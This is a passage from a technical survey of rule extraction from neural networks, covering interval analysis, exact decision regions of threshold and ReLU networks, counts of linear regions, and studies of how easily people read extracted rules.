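5. Repeat this for every pair of layers until the intervals stop shrinking or no values satisfy all the conditions.

These steps never discard values that the network could produce under the starting assumptions, so a contradiction proves that the rule holds for every input in that box.

The two identical units show what the backward step adds. Interval propagation over the whole range of x can't prove that h₁ − h₂ never reaches 0.5. Suppose it does. Since h₂ is at least 0.12, h₁ must then be at least 0.62, and since h₁ is at most 0.88, h₂ must be at most 0.38. Inverting the sigmoids, we find that x must be both at least 0.62 and at most 0.38. No x satisfies both conditions, so h₁ − h₂ never reaches 0.5.

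Proving a tighter claim takes more rounds. If we assume a difference of at least 0.1, the first round only narrows x to between 0.18 and 0.82. This narrows the hidden units' intervals, which narrows x again, and the contradiction appears in the fourth round.

The analysis can still fail to prove true rules, because it treats each layer of weights separately and keeps only an interval for each unit. Suppose a network has three hidden units with very steep sigmoids, which switch on when x₁ − x₂ > 0.5, when x₂ − x₁ > 0.5, and when x₁ + x₂ > 1.6. With inputs between 0 and 1, no two of these conditions can hold together. The output unit fires only when the hidden outputs add up to more than 1.5, so it never fires. But each hidden unit can be on or off, so its interval runs from about 0 to about 1, and these intervals allow two units to be on at once. The analysis therefore stops without finding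 a contradiction, and the rule "always no" remains unproved.

Thrun calls the intervals "overly careful" for this reason. Non-linear methods that consider all the layers together could prove more rules, but he warns that the efficient ones might also accept rules that the network doesn't follow.

### Choosing the boxes

Validity interval analysis can only check a box, so another procedure has to propose one. In his experiments, Thrun started from a single input, whose class the network gives directly, and enlarged the box around it in small steps as long as the analysis could prove that every input in the box gets that class. According to Zilke's master's thesis, the program picks an input feature at random, widens its range by a random amount, and undoes the change if the check fails.

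The order of the steps affects the result. Suppose we start from (0.9, 0.6) in the example unit and raise both upper limits to 1. If we then reduce the lower limit on x₁ as far as possible, it drops to just above 0.4, x₂ has to stay at 0.6 or more, and the box covers 24% of the square. If we reduce the lower limit on x₂ first, it drops to just above 0.1, x₁ has to stay at 0.9 or more, and the box covers only 9%. If we alternate between the two inputs in small steps, the lower limits end near 0.65 for x₁ and 0.35 for x₂, and the box covers about 23%.

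This procedure produced the robot-arm rule from the first section. It started from one safe position and ten limits, an upper and a lower limit for each of the five joints. Growing the box removed eight of these limits. Boxes that started with the tip of the arm close to the table stayed much smaller, because the boundary between safe and unsafe positions was nearby.

Thrun also describes a search in the opposite direction, which starts with the most general claims, "every input is in class C" and "no input is in class C". If the analysis can prove neither, the search splits the box and repeats the analysis on each piece. For the example unit, splitting the square into quarters shows that the upper right is all "yes" and the lower left is all "no", apart from the point where they meet. The diagonal crosses the other two quarters, so these need further splitting. Each round settles half of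 the remaining area, so the settled boxes get closer to the diagonal but never completely cover the square.

A third option is to take candidate rules from a decision tree trained on the same data as the network. The tree finds likely rules quickly, and the analysis then shows which of them provably hold for the network. In principle the rules can be oblique, since the linear programs can include any linear inequality on the inputs.

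### Exact regions of threshold networks

Melnik and Pollack (1999) calculate a network's decision regions as polytopes instead of using boxes. Their Decision Intersection Boundary Algorithm (DIBA) works on networks of threshold units, which output either 0 or 1. With two inputs, each unit in the first hidden layer changes its output along a straight line. (With three inputs the line becomes a plane, and with more a hyperplane.) Between these lines, no first-layer unit changes its output, so the outputs of later layers can't change either. Every decision region therefore has its borders on these lines and its corners where the lines cross or meet the edge of the input space.

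Suppose three hidden units test whether x₁ > 0.2, x₂ > 0.2 and x₁ + x₂ < 1, and the output unit fires when all three are on. The lines where the hidden units switch cross at (0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2), and the "yes" region is the triangle between these points. The lines continue beyond the triangle, but there they aren't borders between different answers. At x₂ = 0.1, for example, crossing the line x₁ = 0.2 switches the first hidden unit, but the answer stays "no" because the second unit is off.

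DIBA therefore has two parts. The first generates every possible corner and edge from the hidden units' hyperplanes. The second tests each one and keeps only those where the network's output changes.

In their first example, Melnik and Pollack trained a network with 80 hidden units to recognise points inside a circle of radius 1. DIBA drew the network's decision region, which was roughly circular, and showed where its border differed from the true circle and which training points the network misclassified. When they zoomed out, they also found regions at least 50 units from the circle that the network classified as inside it. A network with 100 hidden units that had learned a sphere had a similar fault. A method like TREPAN, which samples inputs that resemble the training data, would be very unlikely to find such regions.

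Melnik and Pollack trained a network on a four-dimensional sphere. Because a region with four inputs can't be viewed directly, they calculated the smallest box around the region the network learned. The box's sides were between 10.9 and 14.0 units long, and the fourth input ranged from −7.93 to 6.07. The box around a perfect sphere centred on the origin would have equal sides and symmetrical limits, so the box alone shows that the network learned a distorted shape. But the box is a poor substitute for the region, since even a perfect four-dimensional sphere fills only 31% of the box around it.

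The shapes can also suggest how well a network will handle new data. Another network had 40 hidden units and used three economic measures to predict whether the S&P 500 share index would rise or fall in the following month. It was right on more than 80% of its data, which ran from 1953 to 1994. DIBA found 28 separate regions in the part of the space that contained the data. Most were tiny, but one stretched across the whole space. When Melnik and Pollack cut this region with three planes, it fell into 23 pieces, whereas a convex shape (one without dents or branches) would give at most eight. They concluded that the network had drawn boundaries around individual data points rather than found a general pattern, and would probably do badly on new data. Their reading is reasonable, although they don't report a test on later years.

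The opposite happened in two networks that recognised a vowel sound. The network with two inputs used many separate regions to classify one difficult area correctly. The network with four inputs needed only one region there, mostly because it used the two extra measurements to separate the sounds.

DIBA's regions are exact only for threshold networks, but Melnik and Pollack trained their networks with sigmoid units and treated those units as threshold units for the analysis. This can change the network's answer. Suppose two hidden units both output 0.6 and the output unit fires when their sum is more than 1.5. The real sum is 1.2, so the output unit doesn't fire. With thresholds at 0.5, both hidden units count as 1, the sum is 2, and the output unit fires. The difference probably matters less for the stray regions, since inputs far from the origin push most sigmoids close to 0 or 1.

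Each network in these examples took less than ten seconds to analyse on a late-1990s PC, but the number of crossings grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A better algorithm can't remove this problem entirely, because some networks have exponentially many regions. Melnik and Pollack (2000), in *Exact representations from feed-forward networks*, prove lower bounds that apply to any algorithm for extracting decision regions from arbitrary networks.

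### Working backwards with polytopes

Another way to find the regions is to invert the network, which means starting from an answer and calculating which inputs lead to it. Maire (1999) does this in *Rule-extraction by backpropagation of polyhedra* by passing unions of polytopes back through the network.

Tracing a region back through a layer of weights only requires substitution. Suppose the next layer's sums are z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and they must satisfy 2z₁ + z₂ > 3. Substituting gives 3x₁ + x₂ > 3, which is also a linear inequality, so the region's flat faces remain flat.

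Sigmoid units give these regions curved borders. Suppose the outputs of two sigmoid units must add up to at least 1.2. If the two units have equal input sums, each sum must be at least 0.41. Raising one sum from 0.41 to 2 lets the other fall by about 1.2, but raising it from 2 to 4 lets the other fall by only another 0.5. A single polytope can't match this curved border. A union of many small polytopes can follow it as closely as we like, and Maire reports that his rules can reach any desired level of fidelity, but a closer match needs more polytopes, and so more rules.

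Holeňa (2002), in *Extraction of Logical Rules from Data by Means of Piecewise-Linear Neural Networks*, uses activation functions made of straight pieces instead of curves, so polytopes remain polytopes as they pass through the network. His algorithm can also replace a polytope with a box, and its two variants use different properties of the polytope to decide when to do so.

Replacing a polytope with a box reduces fidelity. For the example unit, the smallest box around the "yes" triangle is the whole square, which is wrong for half of all inputs. The largest box inside the triangle is always right but covers only half of the triangle.

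### The linear pieces of a ReLU network

ReLU networks are already made of straight pieces, because each unit either passes its sum on unchanged or outputs 0. Take a network with two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

output = h₁ + h₂ − 0.5

The answer is "yes" if the output is above 0. For inputs of 0 and 1, this is the XOR function. The hidden units can be on or off in four combinations, known as activation patterns:

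| h₁ | h₂ | When it happens | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x₁ > x₂ | x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 |
| off | on | x₂ > x₁ | x₂ − x₁ − 0.5 |
| off | off | x₁ = x₂ | −0.5 |
| on | on | never | none |

Within each pattern, the output is a linear function of the inputs. The answer is "yes" in two triangles, where x₁ − x₂ > 0.5 and where x₂ − x₁ > 0.5, and "no" in the band between them.

Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, prove that this works for ReLU networks of any depth. If we know which units in the first layer are on, the layer's outputs are linear in the inputs. The second layer's sums are then linear too, and if we know which of its units are on, so are its outputs. The same argument carries through to the last layer. For two hidden layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and output weights W₃, the network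 reduces to

f(x) = Ax + d, with A = W₃S₂W₂S₁W₁,

where S₁ and S₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one, and d collects the biases that get through. Each unit also contributes one linear inequality, which states that its sum is above 0 or that it isn't. Together, these inequalities define the polytope in which the formula applies. If several classes compete, the boundary between any two of them inside the polytope is flat, since it lies where two linear outputs are equal.

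According to Barua and colleagues, this is the basis of OpenBox, which Chu and colleagues published in 2018. OpenBox finds the linear pieces of a network and the exact function on each, but the number of pieces grows so fast that listing them all is practical only for very small networks.

### Turning activation patterns into a tree

Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, organise the activation patterns as a decision tree. Their algorithm, EC-DT, tests the units of the first hidden layer one after another and then those of the next layer. Each test asks whether a unit's sum is above 0. On the branch where it isn't, EC-DT sets the unit's outgoing weights to 0. It can then multiply the weight matrices together and write every later test as a linear inequality on the inputs. (The published pseudocode for this step seems to swap the inequalities for active and inactive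 units.)

Each leaf gives an oblique rule whose consequent is the linear formula for that leaf's pattern. EC-DT then removes any rule whose conditions contradict each other. In the XOR network above, the tree has four leaves, and EC-DT removes one because it requires both x₁ > x₂ and x₂ > x₁. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a different XOR network, which also has four cases, one of them impossible.

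EC-DT had 100% fidelity on all 20 tasks when tested on networks with two hidden layers of five units each. This is expected, because its tree repeats the network's own calculation.

They also present a less exact method called Extended C-Net. It trains a C5.0 tree to predict the class from the outputs of the last hidden layer, then uses the weights to rewrite the tree's thresholds as linear inequalities on the inputs. The table compares its fidelity with that of a C5.0 tree that tests one input at a time.

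| Task | C5.0 on the inputs | Extended C-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Points on either side of a circular arc | 97.5% | 98.6% |
| Which way a balance scale tips | 84.6% | 97.5% |
| Particle collisions (HIGGS) | 84.9% | 86.8% |
| Steering a simulated sheepdog to drive sheep | 92.7% | 98.3% |
| Classifying image segments | 99.8% | 99.0% |

Oblique conditions helped most on the balance scale and the sheepdog task, where many inputs matter only in combination. On image segments and several other data sets, the ordinary tree did about as well, so oblique conditions were not always worth having rules that are harder to understand.

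### Drawing the pieces

Two activation patterns can produce the same linear function. For example, a unit whose outgoing weights are all 0 can switch on or off without affecting the output. Pukowski and Lu (2023), in *SkelEx and BoundEx*, therefore distinguish activation regions, where the pattern stays the same, from linear regions, where the slope stays the same. As it moves through the layers, their first algorithm, SkelEx, merges neighbouring pieces that have the same slope. It stores a function as its critical points, where the slope changes, and the slopes between them.

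They illustrate this with the one-input function

f(x) = max(0, max(0, x + 1) − 2·max(0, x)).

The two inner terms bend at −1 and 0. SkelEx adds them, which gives a function that is 0 up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 0, and then falls steadily, crossing zero at x = 1. The outer ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which creates a third bend at x = 1. The result is shaped like a tent, which is much easier to see from the three critical points than from the formula. With two inputs, the bends are lines on a plane instead of points. SkelEx overlays the lines from all the units in a layer, adds the values at the corners, and cuts each piece where the input to the next ReLU crosses zero.

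The second algorithm, BoundEx, turns these pieces into decision regions. It compares the class outputs inside each piece, cuts the piece wherever the class with the highest output changes, and joins neighbouring pieces of the same class. In the XOR network above, this last step would reunite the "no" band, which the activation patterns split in half along the line x₁ = x₂. Classifying a new input then only requires finding the polygon that contains it.

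Pukowski and Lu tried this on artificial data and on the balance-scale data, which they reduced to two inputs by multiplying the weight and distance on each side. The geometry software they used can't handle more than two dimensions, and even with other software, the number of corners would grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Most of the lines that SkelEx drew did not contribute to the decision boundary, so a description of the network's answers can be far simpler than one of its complete function.

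### One piece at a time

When a network has too many pieces to list, we can still calculate the piece that contains a particular input. Barua and colleagues' tool, Re3, runs the input through the network, notes which ReLU units are on, and combines the weights into a single linear function, using one matrix multiplication per layer. The function gives exactly the network's output for that input and shows how much each feature contributes to it.

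The calculation involves no sampling, so the explanations were identical in 50 runs with different random seeds. LIME, which fits a simple model to samples around an input, was much less consistent. On spam data, its feature rankings had an average correlation of 0.09 between runs.

The predicted class can change inside a linear piece, so a piece is not necessarily a decision region. In an Iris network with two hidden layers, 90% of the test flowers in the largest piece were Virginica, and petal length and width mattered most there. In the second-largest piece, 83% were Versicolor, and sepal length mattered most. A single ranking of the features for the whole network would not show this difference.

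A user can change a feature and calculate the new output exactly as long as the input stays within the same piece, meaning that no unit switches on or off. Re3 estimates how far each input is from the point where a unit would switch. For the Iris flowers, the median distance was 0.145 with two hidden layers and 0.109 with three, after scaling the measurements to a common range.

These distances may be too large. The published formula divides a unit's sum by the length of its own weight vector. This gives the distance in the original inputs for the first hidden layer, but for later layers it gives the distance in the previous layer's outputs. If the first layer multiplies a change by ten, the safe change to the input is a tenth of the formula's distance. Multiplying the weights back to the inputs, as Re3 does for the output, would correct this.

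### Bounding the set of inputs

Current work on verifying neural networks often bounds the preimage of a chosen output, which is the set of all inputs that lead to it. This falls between finding a single piece of that set and listing every piece. An inner bound contains only inputs that provably give the output, and an outer bound contains every input that could.

One way to calculate such bounds is to replace each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. If a unit's sum z lies between −1 and 1, then max(0, z) is at least 0, at least z, and at most (z + 1)/2. In the XOR network, h₁ is therefore at least x₁ − x₂, and h₂ is at least 0, so the output is at least x₁ − x₂ − 0.5. This proves that the answer is "yes" throughout the triangle where x₁ − x₂ > 0.5. Using the other lower bound for each unit proves the same for the opposite triangle.

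The outer bound doesn't yet rule out "yes" anywhere, because adding the two upper lines gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 and an output of at most 0.5. Now split the square into quarters. In the lower left quarter, both sums lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so each ReLU is at most (z + 0.5)/2. The two ReLUs add up to at most 0.5, so the output is at most 0 and the whole quarter is "no". The upper right quarter gives the same result. In each of the other two quarters, neither unit's sum changes sign, so the network is exactly linear there and the triangles are exact.

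The inner and outer bounds coincide after a single split. Larger networks need many more splits, and their bounds may never meet, but the process can stop at any time. The answer is then unproved only for inputs between the two bounds.

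## How many rules does each kind of description need?

The number of rules depends mostly on how well the shape of a single rule fits the network's boundary. Boxes fit slanted boundaries badly, so a description made of boxes can need thousands of rules where one oblique rule or a few fuzzy rules would be enough. Fewer oblique or fuzzy rules are needed because each one is more complex.

### Fitting boxes to a diagonal

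The example unit answers "yes" in the triangle where x₁ + x₂ > 1. The rule "if x₁ > 0.5 and x₂ > 0.5, then yes" describes a box that covers half of this triangle. To cover more, we can place n boxes with their lower left corners spaced evenly along the diagonal. The boxes overlap and form a staircase, and the kth rule is

if x₁ > k/(n + 1) and x₂ > 1 − k/(n + 1), then yes.

The staircase leaves n + 1 small triangles uncovered along the diagonal. Each has two sides of length 1/(n + 1) and an area of 1/(2(n + 1)²), so their total area is 1/(2(n + 1)). The "yes" triangle has an area of 1/2, so the boxes miss 1/(n + 1) of it and cover n/(n + 1). Covering 90% of the triangle takes 9 box rules, 99% takes 99, and 99.9% takes 999, while one oblique rule covers all of it.

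No other placement of n boxes inside the triangle does better. The widths of the gaps always add up to 1, and the total area of the gaps is smallest when the widths are equal.

These boxes stay inside the triangle, so every rule is provably correct. The boxes of a decision tree fitted to samples can cross the diagonal. The errors then fall on both sides of the diagonal, in 2n + 1 triangles about half as wide. The table shows the fidelity of both versions when everything outside the boxes counts as "no".

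| Rules | Fidelity, boxes inside the triangle | Fidelity, boxes may cross the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 83.3% |
| 9 | 95.0% | 97.4% |
| 25 | 98.1% | 99.0% |
| 49 | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| 99 | 99.5% | 99.7% |

Without the proof, reaching a given fidelity takes roughly half as many rules, but halving the error still takes about twice as many.

With more inputs, the number of boxes grows much faster as the error shrinks. With three inputs the boundary is a plane, and halving the error takes about four times as many boxes. With ten inputs it takes about 2⁹ = 512 times as many. These figures apply when the boundary slants in every input. If only two of the ten inputs matter, the number of boxes is the same as for the example unit.

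Oblique rules usually need more conditions, rather than more rules, to approximate a curved boundary. If the "yes" region is a disc, one rule with eight linear conditions describes an octagon that covers 90% of it, and 26 conditions cover 99%. A region with dents or branches needs several such rules.

### Ten thousand rules for a robot arm

Thrun's robot-arm experiment shows the same pattern in a network with only five hidden units, trained on 8,192 examples. His program picked joint settings at random. Whenever no existing rule covered a setting, the program used validity interval analysis to grow a new box around it. The rules cover both safe and unsafe positions.

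| Rules extracted | Average coverage per rule | Total coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% |
| 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% |

The first ten rules each add about 3 percentage points to the share of the input space covered. The last 9,000 add about 0.0025 points each, because they fill the gaps near the boundary. The full set has more rules than there are training examples, and almost a sixth of the input space still has no rule.

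The boxes also overlap heavily. Ten non-overlapping boxes of average size would cover 97.9% of the space, but the first ten cover only 30.2%. Each new box starts from an uncovered point and then grows into space that other boxes already cover. A program that avoided this overlap might need fewer boxes, although it would still have to fit them to the curved boundary.

Thrun writes that 11 rules are enough, on average, to cover more than half of the space, but in his table even 100 rules cover only 47.8%. For his claim to hold, the eleventh rule alone would have to add about 20 percentage points. The table's figures imply that covering half of the space takes somewhat more than 100 rules.

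He adds that a finite number of boxes will never cover the whole space, because the boundary is highly non-linear. He also doubts that every network has a compact rule set, and suggests that the best description of a complex network may be the network itself.

### One Iris network, two descriptions

Most comparisons of rule counts are hard to interpret because the networks differ. *Interpretation of Trained Neural Networks by Rule Extraction* (Palade, Neagu and Patton, 2001) avoids this problem by describing the same Iris network in two ways. The first uses rules that give intervals for the flower's measurements, and needs 25 of them to cover 42% of the network's behaviour and 150 to cover 94%. The second uses three fuzzy rules, which the paper presents as equal to the network.

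The interval rules show the same diminishing returns as the robot arm. The first 25 rules add about 1.7 percentage points each, and the next 125 add about 0.4 each. The full list has 150 rules, which equals the number of flowers in the data set.

The fuzzy count is low because the interactive-or construction gives one rule per hidden unit. Three rules with four conditions each correspond to three hidden units with four weights each. The description is no shorter than the network, because it rewrites each weight as a condition.

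The rules that Palade and colleagues print also appear to use the hidden units' biases as consequents, when they should use the units' output weights. The biases are already part of the conditions, where they help set the degree to which each rule holds.

Using the biases as consequents instead of the output weights can reverse the answer. Suppose two hidden units have biases of −2 and 1 and output weights of 2 and −1, and their rules hold to degrees 0.8 and 0.3. Using the output weights gives 0.8 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.3, while using the biases gives −0.8 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = −1.3. If a positive output means "yes", the rules with the biases give the wrong class.

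If the printed numbers are indeed the biases, the three printed rules don't equal the network. Replacing those numbers with the output weights would fix this without adding a rule, so there would still be three rules. The claim that the rules match the network then depends on the algebra of the interactive-or, not on the printed rules.

REX, the evolutionary method, also needed only about four fuzzy rules for an Iris network, but for a different reason. It measures how well the rules agree with the network on the flowers in the data, while a region method also has to describe combinations of measurements that no flower has. This may explain much of the difference between 4 rules and 150.

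### Fuzzy grids

Fuzzy rules handle slanted boundaries better than boxes because neighbouring rules blend into each other. Let the degree of "high" be x and the degree of "low" be 1 − x, let "and" multiply the degrees, and add up the consequents weighted by these degrees. Four rules then reproduce the example unit's boundary exactly:

- if x₁ is high and x₂ is high, then 1
- if x₁ is high and x₂ is low, then 0
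- if x₁ is low and x₂ is high, then 0
- if x₁ is low and x₂ is low, then −1

The output is x₁x₂ − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂), which simplifies to x₁ + x₂ − 1. It is positive exactly where the unit classifies the input as "yes". The same method works for any flat boundary with any number of inputs, but it uses a rule for every combination of terms.

A complete grid has one rule for each combination of terms, so K terms for each of d inputs give Kᵈ rules. With ten inputs, two terms per input give 1,024 rules and three give 59,049. For breast cancer data with 30 inputs, REX used three rules, whereas a complete grid with three terms per input would have about 206 trillion.

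Methods like REX avoid this growth by leaving inputs out of the antecedents. With ten inputs and three terms per input, a rule that mentions only two inputs replaces 3⁸ = 6,561 rules in the full grid. This works well when a few inputs determine the class across large parts of the space. Short rules lose fidelity when many inputs matter together, which may be why REX did worse on the wine data.

### Counting the cells between lines

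For a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, we can draw the lines where hidden units switch one at a time and count the cells they create. A new line that crosses k earlier lines passes through k + 1 cells and cuts each in two. If every line crosses all the others at different points, 80 lines therefore create

1 + (1 + 2 + … + 80) = 3,241 cells.

This is the maximum for Melnik and Pollack's 80-unit circle network, although a description of its answers alone would be far shorter.

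For m hyperplanes and d inputs, a 1975 theorem by Zaslavsky gives the maximum as

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d),

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j hyperplanes from m. With 80 units, going from two inputs to ten raises the maximum from 3,241 to about 1.9 trillion. Once there are at least as many inputs as units, all 2ᵐ combinations of on and off can occur.

### How many pieces a deep ReLU network can have

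Adding layers to a network can multiply the number of linear regions. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) explains this as folding. A layer can map several parts of the input space onto the same outputs, like a sheet of paper folded over itself. Any cut that a later layer makes through the folded sheet then appears in each of those parts when the sheet is unfolded.

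Take three hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and two inputs. The first layer can use 16 units to fold each input 16 times, which stacks 16 × 16 = 256 squares on top of each other. The second layer can do the same again. The last layer can cut the folded square into 529 pieces, the maximum for 32 lines, and each cut appears in all the squares:

256 × 256 × 529 ≈ 34.7 million pieces.

This is a lower bound on the maximum, because some choice of weights achieves it. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) gives an upper bound of 529³, or about 148 million, for the same network. A single hidden layer with all 96 units could produce at most 4,657 pieces.

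### How many pieces networks usually have

Training rarely finds weights that fold the space this neatly. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, argue that the typical number of activation regions, where the same units stay on, is about

Nᵈ/d!,

where N is the total number of hidden units and d the number of inputs. The number of layers doesn't appear in the formula. For 96 units and two inputs it gives 96²/2 = 4,608, almost the same as the maximum for a single layer.

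They prove a related upper bound on the average number of regions per unit of volume, provided the network's slopes stay moderate and its biases aren't too concentrated. The reason is easiest to see with one input. A unit creates a new border each time its sum crosses zero, so to create many borders, the sum has to cross zero many times. This requires very steep slopes or carefully coordinated weights. Random starting weights are unlikely to provide either, and training seems to have difficulty finding them.

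*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, found that the average number of pieces along a line grows only in proportion to the number of units. This suggests roughly 96 pieces for a network with three layers of 32 units. A theorem in *Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a maximum of 33³ = 35,937 for the same network.

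Hanin and Rolnick tested whether a hard task could increase the number of regions. They trained networks with three layers of 32 units to memorise random points with random yes/no labels. The networks started with about 4,608 regions. The number rose as the networks memorised more points, but only by a small factor at every learning rate tested. On the largest task, training failed and the number didn't rise.

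Qi and colleagues repeated this kind of test, counting the regions inside a square exactly. Their networks, which also had three layers of 32 units, started with about 1,150 regions. That is fewer than 4,608, probably in large part because they didn't count regions outside the square. The table shows the average over five networks after 50,000 passes through the training data.

| Random points to memorise | Regions after training |
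|---|---|
| 200 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 41 |

The number of regions first rises with the difficulty of the task and then falls sharply. With 10,000 points, the networks failed to form a useful boundary, so a short list of regions can mean that a network has learned very little. The size of the fall also depends on the training procedure. With 5,000 points, an earlier count gave 452 regions for the usual optimiser (Adam) and 962 for plain gradient descent.

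Qi and colleagues also measured how much of a network's capacity training wastes. They trained three-layer networks to copy one-input functions made of straight pieces. A function with 16 pieces needs at least 5 hidden units in theory, but the smallest network that copied one had 144. No network copied a function with 24 or 32 pieces, even with 192 units.

Even "surprisingly few" regions can be a large number when a network has more inputs. In Qi and colleagues' tests, networks with three inputs and 32 units per layer started with about 12,660 regions inside a cube, eleven times as many as with two inputs. After 100 passes through the data, they had between 6,163 and 12,209, depending on the number of points. A 96-unit network with ten inputs would have about 13 trillion regions if it had about as many as a single layer of the same size.

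### Writing out the whole list

In *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks*, Preto and Finger (2025) measured how long a complete region-based description becomes. Their algorithm lists every polytope and the linear formula that the network computes there. The output unit in their networks cuts off its result below 0 and above 1, so it has three possible states. The description of a network with 50 hidden units could in principle have 3 × 2⁵⁰ entries, or about 3.4 quadrillion. Most of these combinations of unit states are impossible, and the algorithm drops each one as soon as it finds a contradiction.

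Preto and Finger tried the method on 1,100 networks with random weights. The longest list had 1,852 regions and came from a network with five hidden layers of ten units. Networks with 50 units in ten layers of five had at most 228 regions. They conclude that wide layers produce more regions than additional thin ones. However, each network had as many inputs as units per layer, so the wider networks had ten inputs instead of five. The extra inputs probably explain part of the difference.

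The estimates in *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) show the same pattern. Widening a network from two layers of 32 units to two layers of 64 raised the average number of regions from 551 to 1,792. Deepening it to four layers of 32, which uses the same number of units, raised the average only to about 935.

The length of such a list also matters for one kind of fuzzy description. Preto and Finger can translate a list of regions into Łukasiewicz logic in polynomial time if the list meets a technical condition, and all but one of their 1,100 lists did. But their method needs the list first, so it can't translate a network with too many regions to list. They expect this to be a problem for networks of practical size.

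### Why the count itself is hard to find

Published counts aren't always comparable, because researchers define regions differently. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, identify six definitions in common use. Some count every activation pattern, including those that occur only along a line. Others count only the different linear functions, or require each region to be connected or convex. Their example is a network with two inputs and six hidden units that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). It has seven regions under one definition, five under another, four under a third, and three under the other three. A description with one rule for each activation pattern would have seven rules, although the network computes only three different formulas.

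Counting the regions exactly is #P-hard whichever definition we choose, even for networks with one hidden layer, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every network unless a widely held assumption about computation is wrong. An algorithm can quickly check whether a network with one hidden layer has more than one region. With two or more hidden layers, even that check is NP-hard, and Stargalla and colleagues show that under common assumptions no fast algorithm can reliably estimate the number of regions to within an exponential factor.

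## How easily can people read each kind of description?

A yes/no condition on a named input is the easiest kind to read on its own. A whole description is harder, because how easily it reads also depends on how many rules there are, how they are laid out and how they combine.

### What a count leaves out

Researchers usually measure comprehensibility by counting the parts of a description, because counting needs no volunteers and gives the same result every time. *Comprehensibility of classification trees survey design validation* (Piltaver, 2014) gives the leaves of a tree and the conjunctions in a rule set as typical things to count. A program can also include the count in the score it uses to search for rules, as REX does.

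Two descriptions of the same size can differ greatly in how easy they are to read. For example, twelve conditions can form six rules of two conditions or two rules of six. According to Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, long rules are harder to understand even when the total number of conditions is the same. Prior knowledge matters too. In one study they review, users found some simple trees less comprehensible, probably because the trees contradicted what they already knew.

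The number of conditions is also a poor guide to how easily people can read an M-of-N rule. "All of these 10" and "at least 5 of these 10" both have ten conditions, but the first is satisfied by one combination of true and false conditions and the second by 638.

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) argues that a longer explanation can be more convincing than a shorter one, all else being equal. For example, a doctor might more readily accept "high glucose, high body mass index and a family history" as grounds for suspecting diabetes than "high glucose" alone. But people who accept a rule may still be unable to apply it. In his doctoral thesis, Kliegr (2017) collected nearly 3,000 judgements about rules and found limited evidence that people misunderstand the word "and".

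### Experiments on size and layout

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) measured how accurately, quickly and confidently inexperienced users answered questions about each kind of model. According to Piltaver and colleagues' summary of the results, people did better on all three measures with decision tables (grids of combined conditions) than with trees or rules. Larger models made answers slower, less accurate and less confident. People also found it considerably harder to check a general statement about a model than to classify a single case.

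Extracted rules can be presented in a more readable layout without repeating the extraction. Mues, Huysmans and colleagues (2004) redrew rules extracted from a network as tables and diagrams in *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams*. Fidelity doesn't change as long as the redrawn version gives the same answers as the original rules.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) ran the most detailed experiments on rule length, reported in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. Participants used sets of if-then rules to recommend meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. In separate tasks, they predicted the recommendation, checked a given recommendation, and decided whether changing one input would change the answer. The table shows how much each change to the rules increased the time people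 took to answer correctly.

| Change to the rules | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line (tested from 2 to 10) | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| One more term in each output | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
| One more intermediate concept | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −7.9 s | −13.0 s |
| Each input repeated once more | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |

The two effects of concepts were statistically significant for both meals and medicines, and the effect of repetition was significant for neither. Lage and colleagues write that length had a significant effect only for meals, but the p-values in their table show a significant effect only for medicines.

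An intermediate concept is a combination of conditions that several rules share. For example, a rule set might define "feverish" once and then use the word in two rules. This makes the rules shorter, but people were faster when each rule spelled out the combination. Rules from methods such as xDNN(ASP), which define conditions on hidden units and reuse them in later rules, may therefore be slower to read. Familiar concepts may do better, because Lage and colleagues cite an earlier study in which recognisable intermediate terms sometimes sped people up.

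None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told people to put accuracy first, so harder rules slowed people down rather than causing more errors. They also kept only 367 of their 900 recruits, mainly by excluding those who failed the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who could already read such rules, and the rule sets had at most ten lines. At one second per line, ECLAIRE's 1,219 rules for letter recognition would take a reader about 20 minutes for a single input, although nobody has tested whether the rate holds for lists that long.

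### Rules against weights

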